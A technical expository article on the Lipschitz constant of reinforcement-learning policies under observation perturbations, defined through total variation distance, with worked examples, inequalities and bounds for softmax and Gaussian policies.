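# The Lipschitz constant of a policy under observation perturbations, defined by total variation distance

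## Policies, observations and perturbed observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. Observations are rarely exact, because sensors drift, images carry noise, and attackers may tamper with either. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the most that its action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation, so it limits how far such errors can alter the choice of action. A policy with a small constant behaves almost identically on two almost identical observations, but with a large constant, a slight error in a reading may change the action from "push left" to "push right". Researchers use the constant mostly to bound the reward that a policy can lose when its observations are wrong.

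### The decision process

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives a number at every step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Balancing a pole on a cart is the usual small example, and a simulated version called CartPole is a common test in this literature. The cart runs along a track and carries the pole on a hinge. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions push the cart left or right, and the reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is still up.

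A deterministic policy assigns one action to each observation, for instance "push right whenever the pole leans right". A stochastic policy assigns each observation o a probability distribution over actions, written π(·|o). For example, when the pole leans one degree to the right, the policy might push right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. When the sensors are perfect, the observation o is the state s, which is why most papers write π(·|s).

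Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, and the value of a policy from state s is the expected sum

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if the pole never falls and about 39.5 if it falls after 50 steps. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, and it appears in the bounds on lost reward.

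If the angle sensor is slightly off, a pole leaning a little to the left may appear to lean a little to the right, and the policy will push the wrong way. This changes where the cart and pole end up, and the next reading may be wrong too. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the effect of deliberately chosen errors. They trained an attacker to distort CartPole observations by at most 0.05. The attacks reduced the discounted reward of ordinary policies by about 17 per cent on average, and that of policies with a recurrent memory by about 15 per cent. Cruder attacks of the same size, which follow the gradient of the policy's own network, reduced it by only about 5 and 4 per cent respectively. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the errors are chosen as well as on how large they are. Russo and Proutiere also let an attacker in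 the video game Pong shift one object on the screen by a single pixel, and the policy's score fell from the maximum to nearly the minimum.

### What can change

Observation error is one way that use can differ from training. In an observation perturbation, the pole and cart are unchanged but the reading is wrong. The policy's Lipschitz constant is designed for this case. The dynamics can also change. With a heavier pole, for example, the same push has a different effect even if every reading is exact. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, distinguish observation error from model uncertainty, which they assign to a separate framework, the robust MDP. In that framework, the agent observes the true state, but the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set.

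The distribution of situations can also shift with sensors and physics untouched. If every training run started with the pole nearly upright, a run that starts at a steep lean takes the policy through states it has hardly met. Two distributions make this precise, and Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, define both: the initial-state distribution ρ, from which each run starts, and the occupancy distribution

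d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state.

Results in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) show why these cases should be kept separate. At least in the game Jumper, whose levels a program generates, near-perfect resistance to altered pixels did very little for performance on new levels. Without perturbation, a standard policy scored 8.69 on training levels and 4.22 on evaluation levels. The paper's policy, designed to withstand altered pixels, scored 9.10 on training levels at every perturbation size tested and 4.65 on evaluation levels.

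The cases differ in where the change begins, but they interact. A wrong reading leads to a different action, which leads to different states, so an observation perturbation also shifts the occupancy distribution.

### The state-adversarial MDP

The usual formal setting for observation perturbations is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function ν, the adversary, and a set B(s) of permitted perturbations for each state s. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state s with ν(s), which must lie in B(s), and the policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). The reward and next state still depend on s and the action, because the adversary changes only what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of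 a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position. The route may be good for the reported position, but the car can hit a wall because it is somewhere else.

The adversary can represent the worst noise that a sensor of known accuracy might produce. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Under that assumption, ν and π combine into a single policy, π∘ν, and the value gap is the value of π minus the value of π∘ν, both measured in the original MDP. In their experiments on Inverted Pendulum, a pole-balancing task, one standard policy earned a reward of 1,000 with true observations and 92 under the strongest attack they tried.

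An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. In an SA-MDP, a stochastic policy can beat every deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best from all states. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary perturbs the observations so that the best policy for the ordinary MDP earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random, whatever it observes, earns some. Since an optimal policy may not exist, a more modest question is how much a given policy can lose. Zhang and colleagues bound this loss in terms of how far the perturbations can move the action distribution.

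The partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an older model of imperfect observation, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot express a worst case, while Russo and Proutiere model an agent under attack as facing a POMDP. Both are right. Once the attack is fixed, the observations follow a fixed rule and the POMDP fits, but in the SA-MDP the attack is the worst one for whichever policy is under study. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) combines the two ideas by letting the observation probabilities deviate from the model and seeking the largest deviation that keeps the loss of value below a set threshold.

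### The size of a perturbation

An adversary with no limits makes the problem trivial, so B(s) has to be small. It is usually a ball containing all observations within distance ε of the true one. Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule for the length of a vector. Suppose each of the four CartPole readings is off by 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest single error, gives a perturbation size of 0.05. The ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length, gives 0.1, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the errors, gives 0.2. The gap widens with the number of coordinates. If every pixel in an 84 by 84 game image changes by 1/255, the perturbation size is about 0.004 in ℓ∞ and about 0.33 in ℓ2. Values of ε and Lipschitz constants can therefore be interpreted only when the norm is stated.

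A norm also treats all coordinates alike, though the policy may be more sensitive to some than to others. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one reading at a time. Without error, the policy's total reward was about 3,548. An error of 0.2 in the height reading reduced it to 2,169, whereas the same error in the torso angle left it at 3,576. At 0.4, the height error reduced the reward to 1,094, and the torso angle error still did not lower it. Both errors lie within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4 and have the same size under that norm. Rescaling the readings before measuring distance can help, and Zhang and colleagues normalise them in their robot experiments, but no single ε captures differences of this kind.

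### Lipschitz continuity, and why randomness complicates it

For an ordinary function f of one variable, Lipschitz continuity means that some number K satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·|x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant of f, and on a graph it is the steepest slope between any two points. For f(x) = sin(5x) the constant is 5, so an input error of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5. Some functions have no constant. Take a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0: two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the jump give outputs 1 apart, a ratio of 1,000, and closer inputs give a larger ratio still. The rule "push left if the pole leans left, otherwise push right" is a step of this sort.

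The definition applies to any inputs and outputs that have a distance. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) gives it in that general form, with one distance for inputs and another for outputs. For a stochastic policy, the distance between sampled actions is a poor choice of output distance, because the actions can differ even when the policy has not changed. For example, if a policy pushes right with probability 0.8 and left otherwise, two draws at the same observation will give different actions 32 per cent of the time.

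We therefore compare the policy's action distributions. Suppose the probability of a push to the right is 0.80 at a lean of 1.0 degrees and 0.83 at 1.1 degrees. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is then 0.03. This change occurs over 0.1 degrees, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is at least 0.3 per degree.

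Other distances give other constants for the same policy, so two papers can report different numbers without disagreeing. Metelli and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the actions are. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.06 in the example and doubles the constant.

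### A short history

Lipschitz conditions on policies predate the concern with perturbed observations. Metelli and colleagues, who study how often a controller should act, take the Wasserstein version from papers by Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) and Pirotta and colleagues (2015). The total variation version existed by 2019, when Russo and Proutiere stated it as a condition on a policy under attack and used it to bound how much an attack can reduce the policy's value.

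Two papers in 2020 made smoothness a training objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) penalized the largest change in a policy's output within a small ball around each visited state, and described this as essentially measuring local Lipschitz continuity. Their main aim was to learn from less data, and resistance to measurement error was a further benefit. Zhang and colleagues derived a similar penalty from the SA-MDP, with robustness as their aim from the start. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) brought the Lipschitz condition to control theory, with a bound on how much a policy's value can differ between nearby states.

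By 2023, researchers studying perturbed observations were stating the condition explicitly. Bukharin and colleagues related a policy's Lipschitz constant to its loss under observation noise without assuming a smooth environment. Nie and colleagues built a Lipschitz limit into the network instead of encouraging it with a penalty.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published a reward certificate, a proved limit on the worst-case drop in reward, stated in terms of the policy's Lipschitz constant. They present the link to the constant as novel, which overstates its novelty given what Russo and Proutiere had proved six years earlier. Their new contributions are the treatment of deterministic policies and a way to obtain a policy's constant from the weights of the network that produces it.

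Reward can be certified without using the Lipschitz constant. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds the reward of smoothed policies through a divergence between distributions. The Lipschitz condition is still used, including in settings very different from cart-pole. *STA* (2026) applies it to driving policies whose sensor data arrive late, where the size of the perturbation is how much the scene has changed during the delay.

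## Total variation distance and the definition of the constant

Suppose the cart can coast as well as push, so its policy has three actions. At the true observation, the policy pushes left with probability 0.5, coasts with probability 0.3 and pushes right with probability 0.2. At a slightly wrong observation, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Call the first distribution P and the second Q. Total variation distance, TV(P, Q), measures the difference between them with a number between 0 and 1. It has three equivalent definitions.

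### Three forms of the distance

An event is any set of actions, such as "left or coast". TV is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The event "left or coast" has probability 0.8 under P and 0.6 under Q, a difference of 0.2. The difference for "left" alone is 0.1, and no event has a difference greater than 0.2, so TV(P, Q) = 0.2. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in a study of observation noise.

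It is usually easier to take half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2.

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the action that loses it and once for the action that gains it. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum.

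The remaining form uses a coupling, which draws two actions together, with any dependence between them, so that one has distribution P and the other has distribution Q. TV is the smallest probability of disagreement that a coupling can achieve. In this example, independent draws disagree 66 per cent of the time, which is far from the minimum. Valiant and Wootters (2025) show how to construct the best coupling in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*. For each action, take the smaller of its two probabilities, which gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.8 in total. With probability 0.8, draw a single action in those proportions and use it for both. Otherwise, draw one action from the surplus of P (left or coast) and the other from the surplus of Q (right). The joint probabilities are as follows.

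| | Q: left | Q: coast | Q: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: left | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P: coast | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| P: right | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The two actions differ with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. No coupling can make this probability lower, because the probability that both draws produce a given action is at most the smaller of that action's two probabilities.

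If a sensor error moves the action distribution by 0.2 in TV, the random draws with and without the error can be coupled so that the action changes only one time in five. Two draws from an unchanged policy can differ, but the TV distance is still 0 because the best coupling of a distribution with itself uses the same draw twice.

### The global and the local constant

The policy's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

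TV(π(·|o), π(·|o′)) ≤ L · d(o, o′)

holds for every pair of observations o and o′, where d is the distance between them. Equivalently,

L = sup TV(π(·|o), π(·|o′)) / d(o, o′), over all pairs with o ≠ o′.

The supremum, "sup", is the least number that no ratio exceeds. The definition uses it instead of the maximum because the ratios may come as close as we like to L without reaching it. A single pair of observations gives a lower bound on L, but proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers all pairs.

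A policy that ignores its observation has L = 0. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such policies constant and show that observation noise never reduces their reward, though that reward may be low to begin with. At the other extreme, a deterministic policy that switches abruptly from one action to another has no finite Lipschitz constant, for the same reason that a step function has none.

Wu and colleagues define a local constant as well, which fixes one observation and keeps the other within ε of it:

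L_ε(o) = sup TV(π(·|o), π(·|o′)) / d(o, o′), over all o′ ≠ o with d(o, o′) ≤ ε.

The global constant is at least as large as every local one. If the observations form a convex set, such as an interval or a box, the supremum of the local constants over all o equals the global constant, however small ε is. This is because the straight line between any two observations can be divided into steps shorter than ε. If each step changes the distribution by at most M times its length, then by the triangle inequality for TV, all the steps together change it by at most M times the total distance. Considering only small perturbations can therefore lower the constant only if the observation is fixed too.

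The per-step deviation, δ, is the largest TV change that a perturbation of size at most ε can cause at a single step. The definition of L implies that δ ≤ L·ε.

### A worked example

Let the observation o be a single number, the pole's lean to the left in some unit, and let the policy have two actions. It pushes left with probability σ(8o) and right otherwise, where

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at x = 0.

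With two actions, TV is the difference in the probability of "left", so L is the Lipschitz constant of the curve σ(8o). The slope of this curve is 8p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "left". It is steepest at o = 0, where p = ½ and the slope is 8 × ¼ = 2. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) states the general rule that a function's gradient, where it exists, is never larger than its Lipschitz constant, so L is at least 2. L is also at most 2, because the change between two points is the average slope times the distance, and the average slope cannot exceed the steepest. Hence L = 2. No pair of observations reaches a ratio of 2, since the slope is below 2 everywhere except at o = 0, but the ratio approaches 2 as both observations approach 0.

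If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the bound on the change is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 wherever the pole is, but the actual change varies greatly with its position.

| True observation o | Probability of "left" | Largest TV change within 0.05 | Local constant for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.0086 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.00016 | 0.0033 |

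Moving the reading from 0 to 0.05 raises the probability of "left" from 0.500 to 0.599, a change of 0.099, which almost reaches the bound. Moving it from 1 to 0.95 changes the probability by less than 0.0002, about 1/600 of the bound, because the policy is already almost certain to push left at both readings.

The global constant thus describes the policy at its most sensitive point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a large constant does not by itself make a policy fragile. The bound is nearly exact for a well-balanced pole, which stays near o = 0, but it would be very pessimistic for a system that stays near o = 1. Because sensitivity varies with o, the constant also depends on the set of observations in the definition. If o could only lie between 0.5 and 1, this policy's global constant would be about 0.14.

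The bound also weakens with distance. TV distance never exceeds 1, so the bound L·d(o, o′) rules nothing out once the two observations are 1/L = 0.5 apart. The largest TV distance that actually occurs at that separation is 0.76, between o = −0.25 and o = 0.25. In general, L is informative only for perturbations smaller than 1/L, which is 0.01 for a policy with L = 100.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues study random observation errors with fixed probabilities. Under such noise, the agent in effect follows the average of its action distributions over the readings it might receive. The TV distance between this average and the original distribution is at most L times the mean size of the error, and it can be far smaller. Suppose that the true observation is 0 and the sensor is equally likely to read 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Either error alone would shift the probability of "left" by 0.099, to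 0.599 in one case and 0.401 in the other, but the average is still 0.5, so the noise does not change the action distribution at that observation.

### The factor of two

Many papers omit the factor of 1/2 from the L1 form. The constant Bukharin and colleagues use is therefore twice the TV constant, so for the logistic policy it is 4 instead of 2. The larger constant doesn't mean the policy is less smooth. The maximum L1 distance is also doubled, to 2, so the bound still becomes vacuous when two observations are 0.5 apart.

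Using one paper's constant in another paper's theorem can cause errors. Bukharin and colleagues bound the loss from observation noise by a multiple of their L, so substituting the TV constant gives a bound half as large as the theorem supports. Checking the name of the distance does not prevent this error, because some papers, such as *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012), use "total variation distance" for the full L1 norm.

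Wu and colleagues define TV with a factor of 1/2, but one step in their proof for stochastic policies equates the full sum of absolute differences with TV. The bound is still correct because they assume nonnegative rewards. When all action values lie between 0 and some maximum, a change in the action distribution can lower the expected value by at most that maximum times TV, with no factor of two. This argument does not work if rewards can be negative.

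The factor of two between L1 and TV sometimes cancels. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) studies very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. Its policy constant compares an L1 change in the action distribution with an L1 change in the population distribution, so replacing L1 with TV halves both changes and leaves the constant unchanged.

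### Norms and units

L is a rate per unit of observation, so its value depends on the unit. If o in the logistic example is in metres, L is 2 per metre. In centimetres, the same policy pushes left with probability σ(0.08o), and L is 0.02 per centimetre. For an error of 5 centimetres, L·ε is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, as before. This product does not depend on the unit, so it is a better basis for comparing policies than L alone.

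When an observation has several readings, the constant depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Take a policy that pushes left with probability σ(8o₁ + 6o₂). An adversary who can change each reading by up to ε can change 8o₁ + 6o₂ by up to 14ε, so the constant in the ℓ∞ norm is 14/4 = 3.5. If ε instead limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation, the largest change is 10ε, because √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the constant is 2.5. In the ℓ1 norm, the largest change is 8ε, which comes from perturbing only the first reading, and the constant is 2. For an 84 by 84 image, the ℓ∞ constant can be up to 84 times the ℓ2 constant.

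Rescaling the readings also changes which errors count as equally large. Chen and colleagues give each reading its own error limit, which varies with the state, because they argue that a robot about to fall is more sensitive than one standing firmly. At any one state, dividing each reading by its limit turns the box of allowed errors into an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, and the definition of the local constant applies unchanged. Their policy constant uses the ℓ∞ norm but measures the distance between action distributions with the Wasserstein distance, so it is not comparable with a TV constant.

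### Pinsker's inequality and KL divergence

Training methods often replace TV with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

It is zero only when the distributions are identical, but it is not a distance in the usual sense. For the three-action example it is 0.095 from P to Q and 0.107 from Q to P, and it can be infinite. Pinsker's inequality connects it to TV. In the form that Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, gives, it reads

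TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

For the three-action example, the right side is 0.217 and the true distance is 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues use KL because TV is hard to compute for most distributions, whereas KL has an explicit formula for Gaussian policies in terms of their means and covariances. KL is also convenient when an action has several independent parts, such as the torques at a robot's joints, because the divergences of the parts add up to the total, which is not true of TV. By Pinsker's inequality, an upper bound on lost value in terms of TV implies one in terms of KL, though the reverse does not hold in general. Nie and colleagues restate Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value with √KL in place of TV, and the factor in front changes from 2 to √2, as follows from Pinsker's inequality.

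The square root is essential because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so its square root behaves like TV. In the logistic example, moving o from 0 to 0.025 changes TV by 0.050 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0050. Moving it to 0.05 roughly doubles the TV change, to 0.099, but quadruples the divergence, to 0.020. Wu and colleagues write that KL itself bounds the TV distance between Gaussians from above, which is false when the two are close. For example, two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart have a KL divergence of 0.005 and a TV distance of 0.040.

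How much Pinsker's inequality gives away depends on the distributions. For the move from 0 to 0.05 it yields 0.0997, almost exactly the true 0.099. For the move from 1 to 0.95 it yields 0.0039, about 24 times the true change, because KL is sensitive to relative changes in the probability of a rare action. When KL reaches 2, the inequality yields 1 and is useless. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

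TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q))),

avoids this problem. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it as a bound that is never vacuous and that is worse than Pinsker's by at most a factor of √2, when KL is small. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is the tighter of the two up to a KL divergence of about 1.594. Between o = 0.5 and o = −0.5, the logistic policy has a divergence of 3.86. Pinsker's inequality then yields 1.39, and Bretagnolle–Huber yields 0.989, against a true TV distance of 0.964.

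KL divergence has no general upper bound in terms of TV. If P gives probability 0.001 to an action that has probability zero under Q, TV can be as small as 0.001 while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. A policy with a small Lipschitz constant may therefore have large KL changes, and a KL penalty in training can suppress changes that hardly affect TV.

### What total variation ignores

TV measures how much probability moves between actions, regardless of what those actions lead to. Suppose each action's value, the total reward to expect after taking it, lies between m and M. A change in the action distribution can then alter the expected value by at most (M − m)·TV. In the three-action example, let left, coast and right be worth 10, 10 and 0. The expected value falls from 8 under P to 6 under Q, a loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is the most the bound allows. If the actions are instead worth 10, 9 and 10, the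 same change raises the expected value slightly, from 9.7 to 9.8. Whether such a change matters depends on the task. In the grid worlds that Jarne Ornia and colleagues use, some of which contain lava, a single poor action often ends the run with no reward.

Total variation (TV) distance does not depend on which actions gain or lose probability, so a bound in terms of TV holds for every reward function with the same range of values. Using the bound does not require knowing which actions are dangerous, but the bound must allow for the worst case.

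TV distance also does not depend on how far apart the actions are. If a driving policy moves a probability of 0.1 from "straight ahead" to "one degree left", the TV distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1, the same as if the probability had moved to "forty degrees left". The effect is more extreme with continuous actions. Two narrow distributions of steering angles whose centres are a hundredth of a degree apart, a difference no passenger would notice, are at TV distance 1 if they do not overlap.

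One remedy is to tolerate small differences. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), which studies robots that learn from demonstrations, compares policies by the smallest probability, over all couplings, that their actions differ by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, this is TV. With a tolerance of a tenth of a degree, it is 0 for two distributions of steering angles that have the same shape but are shifted by a hundredth of a degree. It is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by the tolerance, so it is small when the average distance that probability has to move is small compared with the tolerance.

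## Computing the constant for softmax and Gaussian policies

Most trained policies are neural networks, and the raw output of the network is not yet a probability distribution. When there are a few actions to choose from, the network outputs one score per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When the action is continuous, such as a motor torque, the network usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the policy draws its action from that distribution. For both kinds of policy, we can bound the Lipschitz constant L in two steps:

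L ≤ c · K.

The network constant K is the most the logits or the mean can change per unit of change in the observation. The conversion factor c is the most the TV distance can change per unit of change in the logits or the mean. Simple formulas give c exactly. K is much harder to find, and most of the uncertainty about a real policy's constant comes from K.

### The conversion factor for softmax

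With logits z₁, …, zₘ for m actions, softmax gives action i the probability

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so only differences between the logit changes affect them. Suppose perturbing the observation changes logit i by uᵢ, and let the spread r be the largest uᵢ minus the smallest. If three logits change by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, then r = 0.4.

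The spread limits how far the probability of any event can move. Let A be an event, such as "left or coast", with probability p. Its odds, p/(1 − p), are the sum of exp(zᵢ) over the actions in A divided by the same sum over the other actions. The perturbation multiplies the numerator by at most exp(largest change) and the denominator by at least exp(smallest change), so it multiplies the odds by at most exp(r), and the logarithm of the odds rises by at most r. A probability is the logistic function σ of its log odds. That curve is steepest in the middle, so the largest possible rise occurs when the log odds go from −r/2 to r/2. The rise is then σ(r/2) − σ(−r/2) = tanh(r/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Hence

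TV ≤ tanh(r/4) ≤ r/4.

For r = 0.4, the bound is 0.0997. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves the same inequality for any pair of distributions and shows that it is sharp. It replaces r with the Hilbert metric, which is the logarithm of the product of the largest values of P(a)/Q(a) and Q(a)/P(a). For two softmax outputs, this equals r.

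As in the logistic example, the bound is very loose where the policy is almost certain of its action. If one action has probability 0.99, a spread of 0.4 produces a TV distance of at most 0.005, while the bound gives 0.0997.

To combine c with a network constant, we have to express r in terms of the norm that measures the change in the logits.

| Norm of the logit change | Largest spread for a change of size a | c |
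|---|---|---|
| Max norm (ℓ∞) | 2a | 1/2 |
| Euclidean norm (ℓ2) | √2·a | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 |
| L1 norm | a | 1/4 |

In the max norm, an adversary can raise one logit by a and lower another by a. In the Euclidean norm, the adversary does best by raising one logit and lowering another by a/√2 each. In the L1 norm, the rise and the fall can total at most a.

Each of the three factors c bounds the same TV distance, using a different norm to measure the change in the logits. When the logits (0, 0) become (0.1, −0.1), the change has size 0.1 in the max norm, 0.141 in the Euclidean norm and 0.2 in the L1 norm. In each case c times the size is 0.05, and the true TV distance is 0.0498. No smaller factor would hold for every policy, because when two actions are equally likely, the ratio of TV distance to logit change approaches c as changes like this one shrink.

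Many policies divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the best-scoring action. Dividing the logits by T also divides their changes by T, so every factor c in the table becomes c/T. In the max norm, c/T is 2 at T = 0.25 and 0.05 at T = 10. Doubling both the logits and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so only the ratio K/T matters.

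Since adding a constant to all logits does not affect the policy, the same policy can have several values of K. Take the logistic policy that pushes left with probability σ(8o), whose true constant is 2. A network could produce it with logits (8o, 0) or with logits (4o, −4o). In the max norm, K is 8 for the first pair and 4 for the second, so c·K is 4 or 2. The bound is twice as large as it need be if the logits share a common movement that softmax removes. A bound based directly on the spread avoids this problem:

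L ≤ ¼ · (largest Lipschitz constant of any difference zᵢ − zⱼ).

For the logistic policy, the difference is 8o in both versions, and the bound is exactly 2.

### Softmax factors in the literature

Published values of the softmax constant vary widely, partly because they refer to different norms. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is 1/2 at temperature 1 for every ℓp norm, provided the same norm measures the change in the logits and the change in the probabilities. Nair lists several papers that had assumed a constant of 1 and one that had reported 1/4. The proof uses the matrix of partial derivatives of softmax, in which the absolute values in column i add up to 2π(i)(1 − π(i)). This sum reaches its maximum of 1/2 when action i has probability one half.

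Nair's theorem gives the TV factor directly when the L1 norm measures both changes. The L1 change in the probabilities is at most half the L1 change in the logits, and TV is half the L1 distance, so c = 1/4, as in the table. In the Euclidean norm the theorem gives the same factor of one half, but TV can be up to √m/2 times the Euclidean change in the probabilities. The resulting constant, √m/4, is correct but weak. For 18 actions it is 1.06, three times the sharp value of 0.354.

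Nair also measured the constant on softmax policies for CartPole and for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with four actions. The test perturbed the logits at states that a randomly initialised agent visited. At T = 0.25, where the theoretical limit is 2, the measured value for CartPole reached 1.9996. The match is probably this close because the agent was untrained. An untrained policy with two actions tends to give each a probability near one half, where softmax is steepest. A trained policy that usually gives one action a probability near one would have much smaller values at most states it visits.

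For their robustness certificate, Wu and colleagues prove that L ≤ (m²/2)·K for m actions, with K in the max norm, but the sharp factor is 1/2 for any number of actions. Their proof bounds every entry of the softmax derivative matrix by 1, which bounds the sum of a column's m entries by m, although that sum is at most 1/2. The proof then multiplies by m again to pass from the L1 norm to the max norm. For CartPole, which has two actions, their factor is 2, which is four times too large. For the full Atari joystick, which has 18 actions, it is 162, which is 324 times too large.

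The difference can determine whether a certificate is useful. In one CartPole experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network towards a constant of 10 and perturbed its observations by up to 0.1. If K is 10, their factor limits the TV change at each step to 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2, which rules nothing out because TV cannot exceed 1. The sharp factor gives a limit of 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the tanh formula, with r at most 2, gives 0.46.

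The certificate in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses a constant that is too small. It takes c = 1/4 for softmax policies but measures the change in the logits in the Euclidean norm, and 1/4 holds only for the L1 norm. When the logits change from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), its inequality limits the TV change to 0.0354, but the true change is 0.0498. The paper justifies the factor by calling the log-partition function, whose gradient is softmax, "1/4-smooth", but by Nair's theorem that constant is 1/2 in the Euclidean norm.

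The network bound that Pedley and colleagues use is usually loose enough that their bound on L holds despite this error, but not always. For example, a one-layer policy with logits (o, −o) has K = √2, and their network bound is also √2. Their formula then gives L ≤ 0.354, but the policy chooses the first action with probability σ(2o), so L = 0.5. Replacing 1/4 with √2/4 corrects the theorem and raises the bound by 41 per cent. Their experiments use Gaussian policies, for which their factor is correct.

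### The conversion factor for Gaussian policies

Consider two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and different means. (From here on, σ is a standard deviation and no longer the logistic function, except where it has an argument in brackets.) Let Δ be the distance between the means divided by σ. The two density curves cross halfway between the means, so the event whose probability differs most is "the action lies on the first mean's side of the halfway point". Its probability is Φ(Δ/2) under the first distribution and 1 − Φ(Δ/2) under the second, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The difference is

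TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

This formula is exact. The curve rises most steeply at Δ = 0, with slope 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and then flattens, so TV ≤ Δ/√(2π). In terms of the distance between the means,

c = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

The linear bound is close to the true TV distance for small shifts and gets looser as the shift grows. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a TV distance of 0.197, against a bound of 0.199. At two standard deviations, the distance is 0.683 and the bound is 0.798. The bound reaches 1 at about 2.5 standard deviations, where the true distance is 0.79.

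A robot with several joints needs a joint distribution over several torques, with a covariance matrix Σ in place of a single variance. The total variation distance depends only on the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of a given size has the largest effect in the direction with the least noise. In the Euclidean norm, c is therefore 1/√(2πλ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in that direction. Pedley and colleagues use this factor. If the shift in the mean is measured in the max norm and all d torques have the same σ, the factor is √d times larger, because every torque can shift at once.

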